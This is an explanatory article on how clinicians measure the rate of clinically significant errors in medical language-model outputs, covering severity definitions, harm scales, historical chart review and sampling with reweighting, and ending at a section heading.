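# Clinician Review of Language-Model Outputs: Establishing the Rate of Clinically Significant Errors

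## What clinician review measures and where it comes from

Clinician review measures how often a medical language model makes mistakes. Doctors, pharmacists or nurses take a sample of the model's outputs, compare each one with the patient's record and mark what is wrong. Hospitals, developers and regulators usually want to know the rate of clinically significant errors, which are mistakes that could change diagnosis, treatment or other management if someone acted on them.

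Suppose a woman who had breast cancer surgery two years ago moves to a new hospital. Her oncologist asks a language model, which has her whole record as input, whether she had chemotherapy before the operation. The record shows that she did, with infusion notes from March to July and the operation in August. But the model answers that she had surgery first and chemotherapy afterwards, which looks plausible because many patients have their treatment in that order.

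A reviewer who reads only the answer will miss the mistake. To catch it, the reviewer has to open the record, find the infusion notes among years of other documents and compare their dates with the date of surgery. A doctor's February letter proposing chemotherapy is not enough evidence that treatment began, because patients sometimes decline or postpone it. The reviewer then has to judge the consequences of the error. This one probably matters, because an oncologist interprets the tumour removed at surgery differently if drugs had already shrunk it, and may choose the next treatment accordingly.

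Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, put this question and 20 others to 14 language models, using the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening or treatment. Accuracy on the question about treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across the models. A grading program marked 95.3% of the 1,664 answers from the most accurate model overall, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, as correct. A medical oncologist then reviewed the 78 answers marked wrong and judged that 15 were correct, 15 had errors that were not clinically significant, and 48, or 2.9% of all the model's answers, had clinically significant errors.

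The statement "3% of answers contain a significant error" means little without some further facts. The 3% is a share of answers, not patients. If each of the 48 errors had involved a different patient, about a quarter of the 183 patients would have had one. The questions concerned a single disease, and the prompt listed the permitted answers. All the records came from one Finnish hospital region. One oncologist decided which errors were significant, and the count excludes any errors among the 1,586 answers that the grader passed. A different sample of the same size would have given a somewhat different count.

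### What a language model does with a record

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, or fragment of text. Given a patient's record and a question, it produces an answer one token at a time, and nothing in this procedure guarantees that every statement has a source in the record. The wording of the question can also affect whether the answer is correct. Saukkoriipi's team asked each question in two versions with the same meaning, and for 16 of the 1,664 questions, one version got a correct answer and the other got an answer with a clinically significant error.

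The model can use only what fits into its input. The Finnish records had a median length of 1,792 words and covered a median of 14 years. Most of the models could take them whole, but the Finnish-language Poro-2 models could not. The accuracy of the larger Poro-2 model fell from 92.6% on the shortest quarter of the records to 6.2% on the longest quarter, where records exceeded the input length it supports. Other systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches the record first and passes on only the passages that look relevant. If the search misses the infusion notes, the model never receives them. Both failures end in a wrong answer, so they look alike to a reviewer.

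### Basic terms

Reviewers compare the model's answer with a reference answer, which experts take from the patient record. In the invented case, the reference answer would be "chemotherapy from March to July, before surgery". The model's answer is an error of commission because it states something wrong. If the oncologist had asked for a summary of past treatment and the model had left out the chemotherapy, that would be an error of omission. Omissions are harder to spot because there is no false sentence to notice.

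A hallucination is content in the output that the source record does not support, such as a course of radiotherapy that appears nowhere in the chart. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a 2026 study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, divides hallucinations into statements with no basis in the chart and statements that contradict it. A model can also make an error of commission without hallucinating, for example by reporting every fact correctly but recommending the wrong drug.

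The most common kind of error depends on the task. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. When the models staged the tumour, their errors were mostly wrong decisions. In the initial work-up and in follow-up after treatment, they more often left out a required decision. A review that looks only for false statements would therefore overstate a model's performance more in some phases of care than in others.

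Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a system sorts cases. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had an expert clinician check a system that looks for medication problems in the records of British general practices. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with a problem whom it flagged, was 100%. Its specificity, the share of patients without a problem whom it left unflagged, was 83.1%. But it got every issue and the proposed intervention right in 46.9% of the 277 patients. Flagging the right patient is easier than identifying the right problem and remedy. Sensitivity can also be measured for reviewers, as the share of real errors that a reviewer finds.

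Agreement between reviewers can mislead when errors are rare. If two reviewers each mark 3 answers in 100 as seriously wrong at random, they will agree on about 94 of the 100, because both leave nearly everything unmarked. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond this chance level. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

A confidence interval is a range of rates compatible with the sample. The medication study's rate of 46.9% has a 95% interval of 41.1% to 52.8%. This interval accounts for chance in which 277 patients were sampled, but not for mistakes in the review. If the clinician judged some bad outputs acceptable, the true rate may lie outside the interval, and reviewing more patients in the same way would not correct this.

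### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation that ends in a rate goes through roughly these steps:

1. The team defines a clinically significant error, usually with the help of a severity scale.
2. It chooses the cases and the unit of counting, which may be a sentence, an answer, a document, a patient or a recommended action. Some teams use an enriched sample, with more difficult or high-risk cases than ordinary practice has. Normand and colleagues drew 100 of their first 300 patients from people who already met an indicator of risky prescribing.
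3. Experts prepare reference answers from the records.
4. Reviewers grade the outputs. They can miss errors, and an answer they have already seen can pull their own judgement towards it, an effect known as anchoring.
5. Where reviewers disagree, a further expert decides. This is adjudication.
6. The team turns the counts into a rate with a confidence interval.
7. If there are more outputs than clinicians can read, an automated grader marks them and experts check only some, usually the ones it flagged. This design is partial verification.
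8. Whoever is responsible for using the model decides whether the rate is acceptable, before release and again once the model is in use.

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) divides similar work into three phases: planning, implementation and adjudication, and scoring and review. In practice, teams merge or skip steps. The clinician in the medication study, for instance, judged the system's findings directly without first writing a reference answer.

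### Why examination scores and word overlap cannot supply the rate

Examination questions are much cheaper to mark than answers about real patients, but they put the relevant facts into a short paragraph and usually offer a list of options, one of which is right. A patient record is far longer, and much of it is irrelevant to the question. The British records held an average of 1,010 coded events per patient. In the medication study, failures of contextual reasoning outnumbered factual errors by six to one. In a typical case, the system applied a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient. An examination that mainly tests medical knowledge would miss most of these reasoning failures.

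A good score on one task with real records does not mean a model will score well on another either. In the throat cancer study, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 94.7 out of 100 for decision quality in diagnosis but 54.2 in staging, and no model scored above 56.0 in staging. A hospital that had seen only the diagnosis score would not have known that the model did much worse in staging. Newer models may do better on both tasks.

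Accuracy also counts every wrong answer the same, whether or not the error is clinically significant. Of the 78 answers that the automated grader marked wrong in Finland, fewer than two-thirds were clinically significant errors.

Word-overlap measures can score a wrong sentence above a correct one. BLEU and ROUGE, the two best known, count the words and short phrases that a model's text shares with a reference text. If the reference is "She received chemotherapy before surgery", the sentence "She received chemotherapy after surgery" shares four of its five words but gets the order of treatment wrong. "Neoadjuvant drugs, yes" shares none but is correct, since neoadjuvant means given before surgery. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, warns that such measures capture superficial similarity and may not preserve clinical meaning. It asks for at least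 two independent experts for each review.

*Clinical Text Summarization*, a 2023 study, found that BLEU tracked physicians' preferences on completeness better than the other automatic measures it tested, while measures based on meaning and medical concepts did better on correctness. Such measures can help a developer choose between two versions of a model, but a hospital cannot use them to determine how many summaries in a hundred could lead to the wrong treatment.

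### Chart review and the Harvard Medical Practice Study

Medical researchers had to count rare, serious mistakes in records long before language models existed. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) reported the first results of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which measured how often hospital care injured patients in New York State. The paper counted an injury as an adverse event if medical care, and not the patient's illness, had caused it, and if the patient had to stay in hospital longer or went home with a disability as a result.

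The team drew a random sample of 31,429 records from about 2.7 million discharges in 1984. Having physicians read all of them would have been very expensive, so the review had two stages. Trained nurses and records analysts first screened each record against a list of warning signs, and about a quarter screened positive. Two physicians then independently reviewed each of these records and rated, on a six-point scale, their confidence that medical management had caused an injury. A case counted as an adverse event if their ratings averaged 4 or more, and a supervising physician settled discrepancies. The team estimated that adverse events occurred in 3.7% of hospitalisations, with a 95% interval of 3.2% to 4.2%.

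Brennan and colleagues also tested their own procedure. Supervisors rescreened 1% of the records, and the first screen had a sensitivity of 89% when compared with their results. Duplicate physician reviews showed that some judgements were harder than others. The two reviews agreed on negligence in 93% of records, but the kappa was only 0.24.

Other researchers adopted the design. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, a systematic review, covered eight studies with 74,485 records, and all eight used nurses to screen the records and physicians to judge them. Many hospitals have since moved to the Global Trigger Tool, which uses a longer list of warning signs. In the 2025 review *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, 75% of the studies used that tool and 15% used the Harvard method.

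### Peer review of radiology reports

Radiology supplied a closer model because its reviewers assess a text. In RADPEER, a programme that the American College of Radiology (ACR) started in 2002, one radiologist scores another's reading of a scan. The scale rates how excusable a mistake is separately from its likely consequences for the patient. A score of 1 means agreement. In ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, a 2 marks an understandable miss and a 3 marks a finding that a radiologist should make most of the time. An added "a" or "b" records whether the discrepancy is unlikely or likely to be clinically significant.

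Counting only clinically significant discrepancies gives a much lower rate than counting all of them. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* compared 1,250 provisional CT reports by trainees with the consultants' final versions. The two differed in 14% of cases, and the difference was clinically significant in only 6%.

Radiologists also learned that the rate depends on who does the scoring. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* reported discrepancies in 0.7% of cases, against 2.9% to 4.4% in earlier RADPEER studies. The mix of scans may explain part of the difference, and so may individual scoring habits, since the share of cases given a score of 2 had ranged from 0% to 7.3% across radiologists at one institution. One safeguard is to add readers. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* describes a random sample of 23,199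 scans in Moscow in which a second expert checked any discrepancy that the first considered significant, and a third decided if they disagreed.

### What carried over to language models

Much of this method has carried over to evaluations of language models, including sampling from real records, independent expert judgement, adjudication, and a separate count of clinically significant errors. The Finnish study also uses the Harvard study's two-stage review, with an automated grader in place of the nurses and an oncologist in place of the physicians. The Harvard team measured how much its first screen missed, but the Finnish figure of 2.9% comes with no equivalent check on the answers the grader passed.

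Harvard's physicians looked for injuries that had already happened to patients. Reviewers of a model's output usually judge what could happen if a clinician relied on it, as radiologists do when they call a discrepancy likely to be significant. Reviewers can therefore find dangerous errors before anyone is harmed, but their severity ratings are partly predictions.

### How common clinician review is, and how researchers usually do it

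Expert judgement is the most common way of testing medical language models. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, a 2024 review of 142 studies, found that 80 relied on medical professionals and 53 on test questions. Fewer studies use real patient data. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a 2025 review of 187 studies, found that 45 did.

The reviews tend to be small. Tam and colleagues examined 142 studies of human evaluation and found that most assessed 100 outputs or fewer. Studies of clinical decision support, where a mistake can do the most damage, had the lowest median number of evaluators. Only 29% of the studies reported that evaluators were blinded to whether a person or a model had written the text, and 56% did not report whether they were blinded.

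*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025. Their panels generally had five members or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty, and the most common rating scale had five points.

Average scores on a five-point scale can hide the errors that matter most. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a 2026 study from a Dutch hospital, eight blinded clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both the model and the physicians. Yet the reviewers rejected 9 of the model's summaries (3.1%) as untrustworthy, and both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the model's summaries, compared with 95.5% of the physicians'. A reviewer may distrust a summary for reasons other than a clinically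 significant error, so researchers have to ask about harm directly to measure the rate of such errors. Only two of the 26 clinical studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed rated the potential for harm.

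## Defining a clinically significant error

Before reviewers can count harmful mistakes, they need a rule for which mistakes qualify. Published evaluations use several rules, and the same answer can have anywhere from zero to three significant errors depending on the rule.

Suppose a woman with a chest infection registers with a new doctor, who asks a language model to summarise her medical history before prescribing an antibiotic. The summary has three errors. It leaves out her penicillin allergy. It dates her breast cancer diagnosis to March 2021 instead of March 2023. She takes hormone tablets to stop the cancer returning, and her oncologist plans to end them five years after the diagnosis. The summary also misspells the name of the clinic that treated her.

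### Significant or insignificant

The simplest rule sorts errors into two groups. In the Finnish record study, Saukkoriipi and colleagues called an error clinically significant if it had "potential to influence diagnostic reasoning, treatment decisions, or patient management". They defined an insignificant error as "an inaccuracy unlikely to affect clinical judgment or patient care". By this rule, the invented summary has two significant errors, because the doctor might prescribe penicillin or stop the hormone tablets two years early. The misspelled clinic name is insignificant because it would not change how the doctor treats the woman.

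The two halves of the rule overlap, though, because an error can have the potential to influence treatment and still be unlikely to do so. If the oncologist manages the tablets from a separate, correct record, the wrong date probably won't affect the treatment, so two reviewers could fairly disagree about whether the error is significant.

*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), a study of automated grading for radiology reports, uses a somewhat stricter definition. Significant errors are those that "meaningfully alter, mislead, or distort clinical decision-making", while stylistic variation and minor wording changes are insignificant. A third and higher class, "critical", is for reports that contradict themselves, because contradictions can destroy a clinician's trust. If the summary gave 2021 in one line and 2023 in another, the date error would be classed as critical. Yet the doctor would be more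 likely to notice the contradiction and check the record, so the class does not measure danger to the patient.

### Scales of harm

Graded scales separate a rash from a death, which a two-way split cannot do. The most general one comes from the World Health Organization's (WHO's) *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009). It has five degrees of harm:

- **None:** the patient has no symptoms and needs no treatment.
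- **Mild:** symptoms are mild, any harm is minimal or short-lived, and the patient needs at most extra observation, tests or minor treatment.
- **Moderate:** the patient needs an intervention such as a further operation, stays longer in hospital, or suffers permanent or long-term harm.
- **Severe:** the patient needs life-saving or other major treatment, has a shorter life expectancy, or suffers major permanent or long-term harm.
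- **Death:** on the balance of probabilities, the incident caused the death or brought it forward in the short term.

Each degree of harm combines its severity, its duration and the treatment it requires. WHO acknowledges this and says that people naturally weigh these factors together when assigning a degree.

The other widely known scale covers only medication errors. The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022) sorts them into nine categories. Category A is for circumstances that could cause an error, and B is for errors that did not reach the patient. In C, the error reached the patient but caused no harm. In D, the patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it. Categories E to I involve harm. E is temporary harm that required intervention, F is temporary harm that required a hospital stay, G is permanent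 harm, H is for patients who needed intervention to sustain life, and I is death. The order is debatable in places, since a patient who needed resuscitation but recovered fully falls in H, which ranks as more severe than a permanent disability in G.

Both scales grade what happened to a patient. NCC MERP adopted its index to classify errors by the severity of their outcome, and hospitals use it to track errors in care they have already given. If the woman's summary were part of a test on old records, none of its three errors would have reached her, so the number of harmful errors would be zero no matter how dangerous the summary was.

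Evaluators therefore have to choose a predicted outcome to grade instead. A typical reaction to penicillin in an allergic patient might be a rash that clears up with tablets, which would be mild on the WHO scale and E on the NCC MERP index. Ending hormone treatment early would typically cause no symptoms, so the wrong date would be graded "none" or C. The summary therefore has one harmful error if reviewers grade by typical outcomes, but two if they grade by the worst plausible ones, which are a fatal allergic reaction and a return of the cancer. The misspelled clinic name causes no harm under either approach and is not a medication error.

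### Severity combined with likelihood

Safety engineers deal with the choice between typical and worst outcomes by grading likelihood as well as severity. England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards for managing the clinical risks of software. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) applies to organisations that use the software, and a companion standard applies to manufacturers.

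The safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, a specification for sharing care records, shows how such grading works. It rates each hazard on five levels of consequence and five of likelihood, then uses a grid to combine these into a risk score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 is acceptable, and 2 is tolerable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth. A score of 3 is undesirable, and 4 and 5 are unacceptable. The death of one patient is a "major" consequence, and the deaths of several are "catastrophic". The second-lowest consequence level is called "significant", but it includes minor injuries, so it should not be confused with a clinically significant error.

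For the missing allergy, a reviewer might judge death to be of "low" likelihood, meaning it could occur but usually will not. One death at low likelihood scores 3. A rash is a "minor" consequence and scores 2 even at "medium" likelihood. A return of the cancer because of the wrong date would be major, but at "very low" likelihood it also scores 2. The misspelled clinic scores 1. If the team counts scores of 3 or more as significant, the summary has one significant error, the missing allergy.

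The result changes if the same fault affects many patients. A model that regularly leaves out allergies could cause several deaths, which raises the score from 3 to 4. The grid is therefore better suited to a recurring fault than to a single answer. It also requires an estimate of how often the fault occurs, which is part of what clinician review is meant to find out. A hospital can use the error rate as an input to the grid, but it would first have to decide what likelihood means for one answer before using the grid to define errors.

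Neither standard was written with language models in mind. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the current versions, published in 2018, do not adequately address the risks of artificial intelligence. A consultation on revising them closed in September 2026.

The table shows the invented summary under each rule.

| Rule | Wrong date | Missing allergy | Misspelled clinic | Errors counted |
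|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mistake | Counts | Counts | Counts | 3 |
| Potential to influence care (Saukkoriipi and colleagues) | Significant | Significant | Insignificant | 2 |
| WHO scale, harm that actually occurred in the test | None | None | None | 0 |
| WHO scale, typical outcome, mild or worse | None | Mild | None | 1 |
| WHO scale, worst plausible outcome, mild or worse | Severe | Death | None | 2 |
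| NCC MERP index, typical outcome, E or higher | C | E | Not covered | 1 |
| NHS grid, worst plausible outcome for one patient, 3 or higher | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

### How radiologists separate the two kinds of error

Radiology has the most developed public data on this distinction. For the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, six board-certified radiologists compared automatically produced reports with the original radiologist-written ones and marked clinically significant and insignificant errors. According to *RadOT-Eval* (2026), the dataset has 200 pairs of reports, four for each of 50 chest X-ray studies. *FineRadScore* (2024) reports that the radiologists counted significant and insignificant errors separately in each of six categories: false findings, omitted findings, wrong locations, wrong severity, and two that concern comparisons with earlier scans.

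This design separates the type of error from its significance, so an omitted finding or a false one can be either significant or insignificant. But *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out that ReXVal gives only the final counts, without the radiologists' reasons for calling an error significant. If two radiologists disagree, a later researcher cannot tell whether they interpreted "significant" differently or expected different consequences for the patient. A short note with each grade, such as "hormone tablets may stop early", would make this clear with little extra work.

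*RaTEScore* (2024) raises a separate problem with raw error counts, which tend to rise with report length. In ReXVal, reports of fewer than ten words commonly had no errors, while those of more than 25 words averaged over three, because longer text has more room for errors. A model could therefore lower its count by writing less, unless reviewers also count omissions.

The people who design a test may judge significance differently from the people who grade it. *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors in radiology reports, intending all of them to be clinically significant. Four radiologists, who did not know which errors had been planted, logged 1,582 errors and judged 29% of them significant. They graded 71% of the hallucinations insignificant, since an added finding is often benign. The share of all errors judged significant was about 35% in chest reports and 24% in abdominal reports. By the radiologists'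 judgment, a list of "serious" error types drawn up in advance would have greatly overstated the rate of significant errors in these reports.

Researchers have begun to collect similar judgements outside radiology. For *MedVAL-Bench*, 12 physicians marked clinically significant errors in 840 texts that language models had written for six kinds of medical task.

### What the protocol has to settle

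A team can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing down its rules before grading begins. The usual definition already counts potential harm, and this makes sense even when real outcomes are available. In one of WHO's examples, a nurse gives a patient a unit of blood meant for someone else. If the blood happens to be compatible, this is a "no harm incident", but if it is not, the patient may die. The mistake is the same in both cases, and a model's measured error rate should not depend on the patient's luck. Actual harm is still worth recording separately once a model is in use.

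The definition leaves open whether the clinician checks the answer before acting on it. The doctor's prescribing software might have the allergy on record and block the penicillin, and a careful doctor would ask the patient anyway. A reviewer who assumes such checks will find fewer significant errors, but the resulting rate depends on the checks as well as the model, and may not hold at a hospital with weaker software. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, graded errors by what a clinician acting on the content would do. This seems the better basis for an error rate, because a hospital can then estimate how many errors its own checks would catch. WHO likewise treats the detection of an incident, and whatever limits its damage, separately from the harm itself.

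Reviewers also need to know how far to follow an error's consequences. A workable rule is to ask them for the worst outcome that a clinician would reasonably guard against in that setting, and to have them write it down. If they used the worst conceivable outcome instead, nearly every error would count as significant. Even the misspelled clinic name could send a request for old records astray and delay treatment. If they used only the most likely outcome, they would miss the fatal allergic reaction, which is rare but is the main reason for recording allergies.

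WHO defines an error of omission as failing to do the right thing, so counting omissions requires a rule about what the answer should have contained. The missing allergy is an error because the doctor asked for a medical history. If the doctor had asked only for the date of diagnosis, leaving out the allergy would have been correct. The protocol can list the items that each kind of answer must include, such as allergies, current drugs and major diagnoses. Some tasks hardly test for omissions. The Finnish models, for example, had to reply with a single word or number in most cases.

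The NCC MERP medication index can also mislead here because it counts an error of omission as reaching the patient. That makes sense when a nurse forgets a dose. But if the team applied the rule literally to a model's summary, the missing allergy would count as having reached the woman even if no one had read the summary. The team has to specify that the rule applies to omitted care and not to omitted text.

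Some answers differ from the reference answer but are defensible. For example, a tissue sample taken on 28 February might lead to a pathology report on 3 March, and either date could serve as the date of diagnosis. Allaf and Ozcan handled such cases by accepting any figure within a debated range and requiring reviewers who called a figure incorrect to state the correct value or range. They applied this rule to 53 answers that a program had flagged for giving numbers without adequate sources, and judged nine incorrect, 36 acceptable but unsourced, and eight impossible to determine. If they had counted every flagged answer as wrong, they would have reported almost six times as many errors.

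### Whether frequent hallucination means dangerous hallucination

Many evaluations report only how often a model hallucinates. If the models that hallucinate most also make the most dangerous errors, that measure might be enough for choosing between them. Allaf and Ozcan tested this idea in orthodontics. In May and June 2026 they asked five models 100 questions. Most of the models were well behind today's leading systems. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a non-existent brace or treatment protocol, to test whether the models would accept it as real.

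The researchers sorted the errors into three tiers. The clinical tier covered content that could alter treatment, mainly invented protocols and incorrect figures. The operational tier covered invented devices, on the reasoning that they waste a clinician's time and money. The "epistemic" tier covered untraceable references and discoveries credited to the wrong person, because these make an answer harder to check without changing its advice.

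Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) had an error in the clinical tier. Each model answered 100 questions, so each count below is also a percentage.

| Model | Answers with any hallucination | Answers with an error in the clinical tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 13 |
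| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 16 |

The two measures rank the models in almost the same order, although Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the rankings differ. Only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o change places, and they differ by one answer on the first measure and two on the second. The more important change is that the gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 27 points on hallucinations to 6 points on clinical errors. No pair of models differed reliably on clinical errors after correction for multiple comparisons, but this does not show that the models are equally safe, because with 100 questions the study had only a 56% chance of detecting a 6-point difference.

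Citations explain most of the larger gap. Llama 3.3 gave an average of 10.8 references per answer, and about half of them were missing from the databases. Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average of 3.0, and about 16% of them were missing. A hospital that chose between these models by hallucination rate would mostly be choosing the one with fewer and more accurate citations.

Allaf and Ozcan devised the severity tiers after completing their main analysis, but fixed them before calculating any results by tier. They assigned whole categories of error to a tier, and no clinician outside the team rated the individual answers. People who already know their data can unintentionally draw boundaries that suit it, so the comparison is better read as a hypothesis for a new study than as a confirmed result.

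They recalculated the results under six definitions to check how much the boundary mattered. The share of answers with a clinical error ranged from 11.4% to 43.6%. Even under the broadest definition, this was less than half the hallucination rate, so the finding that most hallucinations were not clinically significant holds up fairly well. The finding that the models were hard to tell apart is weaker. When invented devices were counted as clinical errors, the rate rose from 13.0% to 24.8% and the differences between models became clear again. Counting them is easy to defend, since a clinician who looks for a non-existent device may fail to use a suitable real one.

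The 13% also depends heavily on the trick questions, which contained an invented element. Clinical errors appeared in 60 of the 225 answers to these questions and in 5 of the 275 answers to the others. The difference is partly due to the scoring, which could register an invented protocol only when the question contained something invented. Allaf and Ozcan recommend that clinicians rate each of the 500 answers without knowing which model wrote it, which would show whether the tiers match clinical judgement.

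## Choosing the cases and the unit to count

An error rate applies only to the kind of case that reviewers checked. If a general practice wants a model to summarise the record of every new patient, the test cases should be new patients' records, with the mix of short and long histories the practice will see. The team also has to decide what to divide the errors by, because the same errors give a much lower rate per sentence than per patient.

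### Real and synthetic records

Privacy rules make real records hard to obtain, so many teams test models on synthetic ones. Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, measured how much this changes the results. Their system reads breast cancer pathology reports and fills in fields such as the procedure and the tumour site. They tested seven models on 864 synthetic examples and on 6,651 fields that experts had annotated in 90 real reports. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 97.8% of the values in the synthetic examples but 87.7% in the real reports. The weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 90.2% to 61.8%.

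Hart and Bergamaschi put the gap between results on synthetic and real data at 11 to 32 percentage points, but only their synthetic figure includes credit for correctly leaving a field empty. Comparing only the values that each model should have found gives a gap of 10 to 28 points. This is still large, since the best model's failure rate rose from about 2% on synthetic data to 12% on real data.

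Both tests ranked the seven models in the same order, so synthetic records can help a developer choose between models even when they give a poor estimate of the error rate. For this reason, *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* treats the accuracy it measured on synthetic lung cancer records as an upper bound. Its records probably lacked the private shorthand and the contradictions between documents that real charts contain. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* adds that synthetic notes do not reproduce how common each condition is. The mix of conditions could therefore be wrong even if every note were realistic.

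Real records can also become partly artificial when software removes identifying details. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarise notes from 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Redaction had left gaps in the notes, and GPT-4 filled 15 of them with invented content. One of these inventions, the most dangerous error in the study, gave the diagnosis as vertigo, probably due to a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. In ordinary use the model would have had the full note and might not have made this mistake.

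### Random sampling, consecutive sampling and exclusions

In a random sample, the team selects eligible cases for review by chance. In a consecutive sample, it takes every case that arrives in a given period. Consecutive sampling needs no complete list of cases and leaves little room for picking the easy ones, but the period may be unrepresentative. For example, a week in January will have more chest infections than a week in July.

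*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, came close to consecutive sampling. Its physicians assessed 10 draft notes on two days within three weeks, a number meant to cover most of their notes on those days. But if physicians can choose the days, they may choose quiet ones.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) used random sampling in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of an advice tool at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. The team drew 1,500 consultations at random from five age bands, in proportion to the number of patients in each. It set some aside, mostly to train the reviewers, and assessed the remaining 1,469. The tool had made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of these,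 or 7.8%.

That 7.8% applies to consultations in which a clinician chose to ask for advice. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations, and the sample included only those in which they had picked the most detailed of its four options. As Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge, clinicians may have used it more often for complex cases. If the tool ran automatically for every patient, the rate could change even with the same model.

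Exclusions can narrow a random sample too. Williams and colleagues drew their 100 visits from 202,059 eligible ones. They had already excluded patients admitted to hospital, notes without the usual sections, and notes of 3,500 tokens or more, which would not have left GPT-3.5 enough room for its answer. These exclusions were practical, but admitted patients are usually sicker, and long notes give a model more to miss. The results therefore apply to patients who went home and had fairly short, complete notes.

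A hospital planning to use a model on all its patients needs the difficult records in the sample. If a record is too long for the model, the team can count the case as a failure or report it separately, but dropping it makes the model look better than it is.

### Why teams oversample high-risk patients

A random sample may contain very few of the patients for whom an error would matter most. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, give the example of a program that searches records for patients with a particular disease. If 2% of patients have the disease, a random sample of 500 will include about 10 of them. If the program identifies nine of those 10, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the confidence interval runs from about 60% to nearly 100%, so clinicians would have read 500 charts and learned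 little about how often the program misses the disease.

The usual remedy is an enriched sample. Suppose that 10% of a practice's patients are high-risk, perhaps because they take many drugs, and that a model makes a clinically significant error in 12% of their summaries and 2% of everyone else's. The team reviews 100 summaries from each group and finds 12 errors in the high-risk group and 2 in the other, for a total of 14 errors in 200 summaries, or 7%.

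But high-risk patients make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the practice. To get the rate for ordinary use, the team multiplies each group's rate by its share of the practice:

(10% × 12%) + (90% × 2%) = 1.2% + 1.8% = 3%

The same correction can be made patient by patient. If the practice has 10,000 patients, the team reviewed one in 10 of the 1,000 high-risk patients and one in 90 of the other 9,000. Each error found in a high-risk patient counts as 10 errors, and each error found in another patient counts as 90. The 12 high-risk errors then count as 120 and the 2 others as 180, for a total of 300 errors among 10,000 patients, or 3% again. Epidemiologists call these multipliers inverse probability weights. *Individual- and population-level associations of mental disorders with intentional self-harm* used them in Catalonia, where the sample included everyone with a recorded episode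 of suicidal thoughts or self-harm but only some of the other residents.

Enrichment does not always make the overall rate more precise. In the invented practice, the half-and-half sample has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a simple random sample of 200. Each error in the high-risk group adds 0.1 points to the estimate, while each error in the other group adds 0.9. If the reviewers overlooked one of the two errors among ordinary patients, the estimate would fall from 3% to 2.1%. With these rates, taking about a fifth of the sample from the high-risk group would give the most precise estimate of the overall rate. An even split makes more sense when the team mainly wants to know how the model performs for high-risk patients.

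Reweighting works only if the team knows each group's share of ordinary practice and picks cases at random within each group. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* used 54 emergency cases that its researchers chose for a balance of difficulty. Because no one knows how many ordinary patients each case represents, the results cannot be reweighted to give an error rate for ordinary practice, though they can still reveal weaknesses.

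Ignoring the sampling can also make a system look better than it is. In another of Bhasin and colleagues' examples, a program flags 100 of 1,100 patients as having a disease. Reviewers check 50 flagged patients and confirm 49 cases. They check 50 unflagged patients and find three cases the program missed. Counting only the reviewed patients gives a sensitivity of 49 out of 52, or 94%. But the reviewers checked only 50 of the 1,000 unflagged patients, so the three missed cases represent about 60. The 49 confirmed cases represent 98. The corrected sensitivity is 98 out of 158, or 62%.

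According to a summary by DiMe Society, a digital medicine organisation, the US requirements for software that detects abnormalities on scans similarly allow developers to include extra challenging cases, but these should not bias the evaluation. A team can meet that condition by publishing the rate for each group alongside the reweighted total.

### What the rate is a share of

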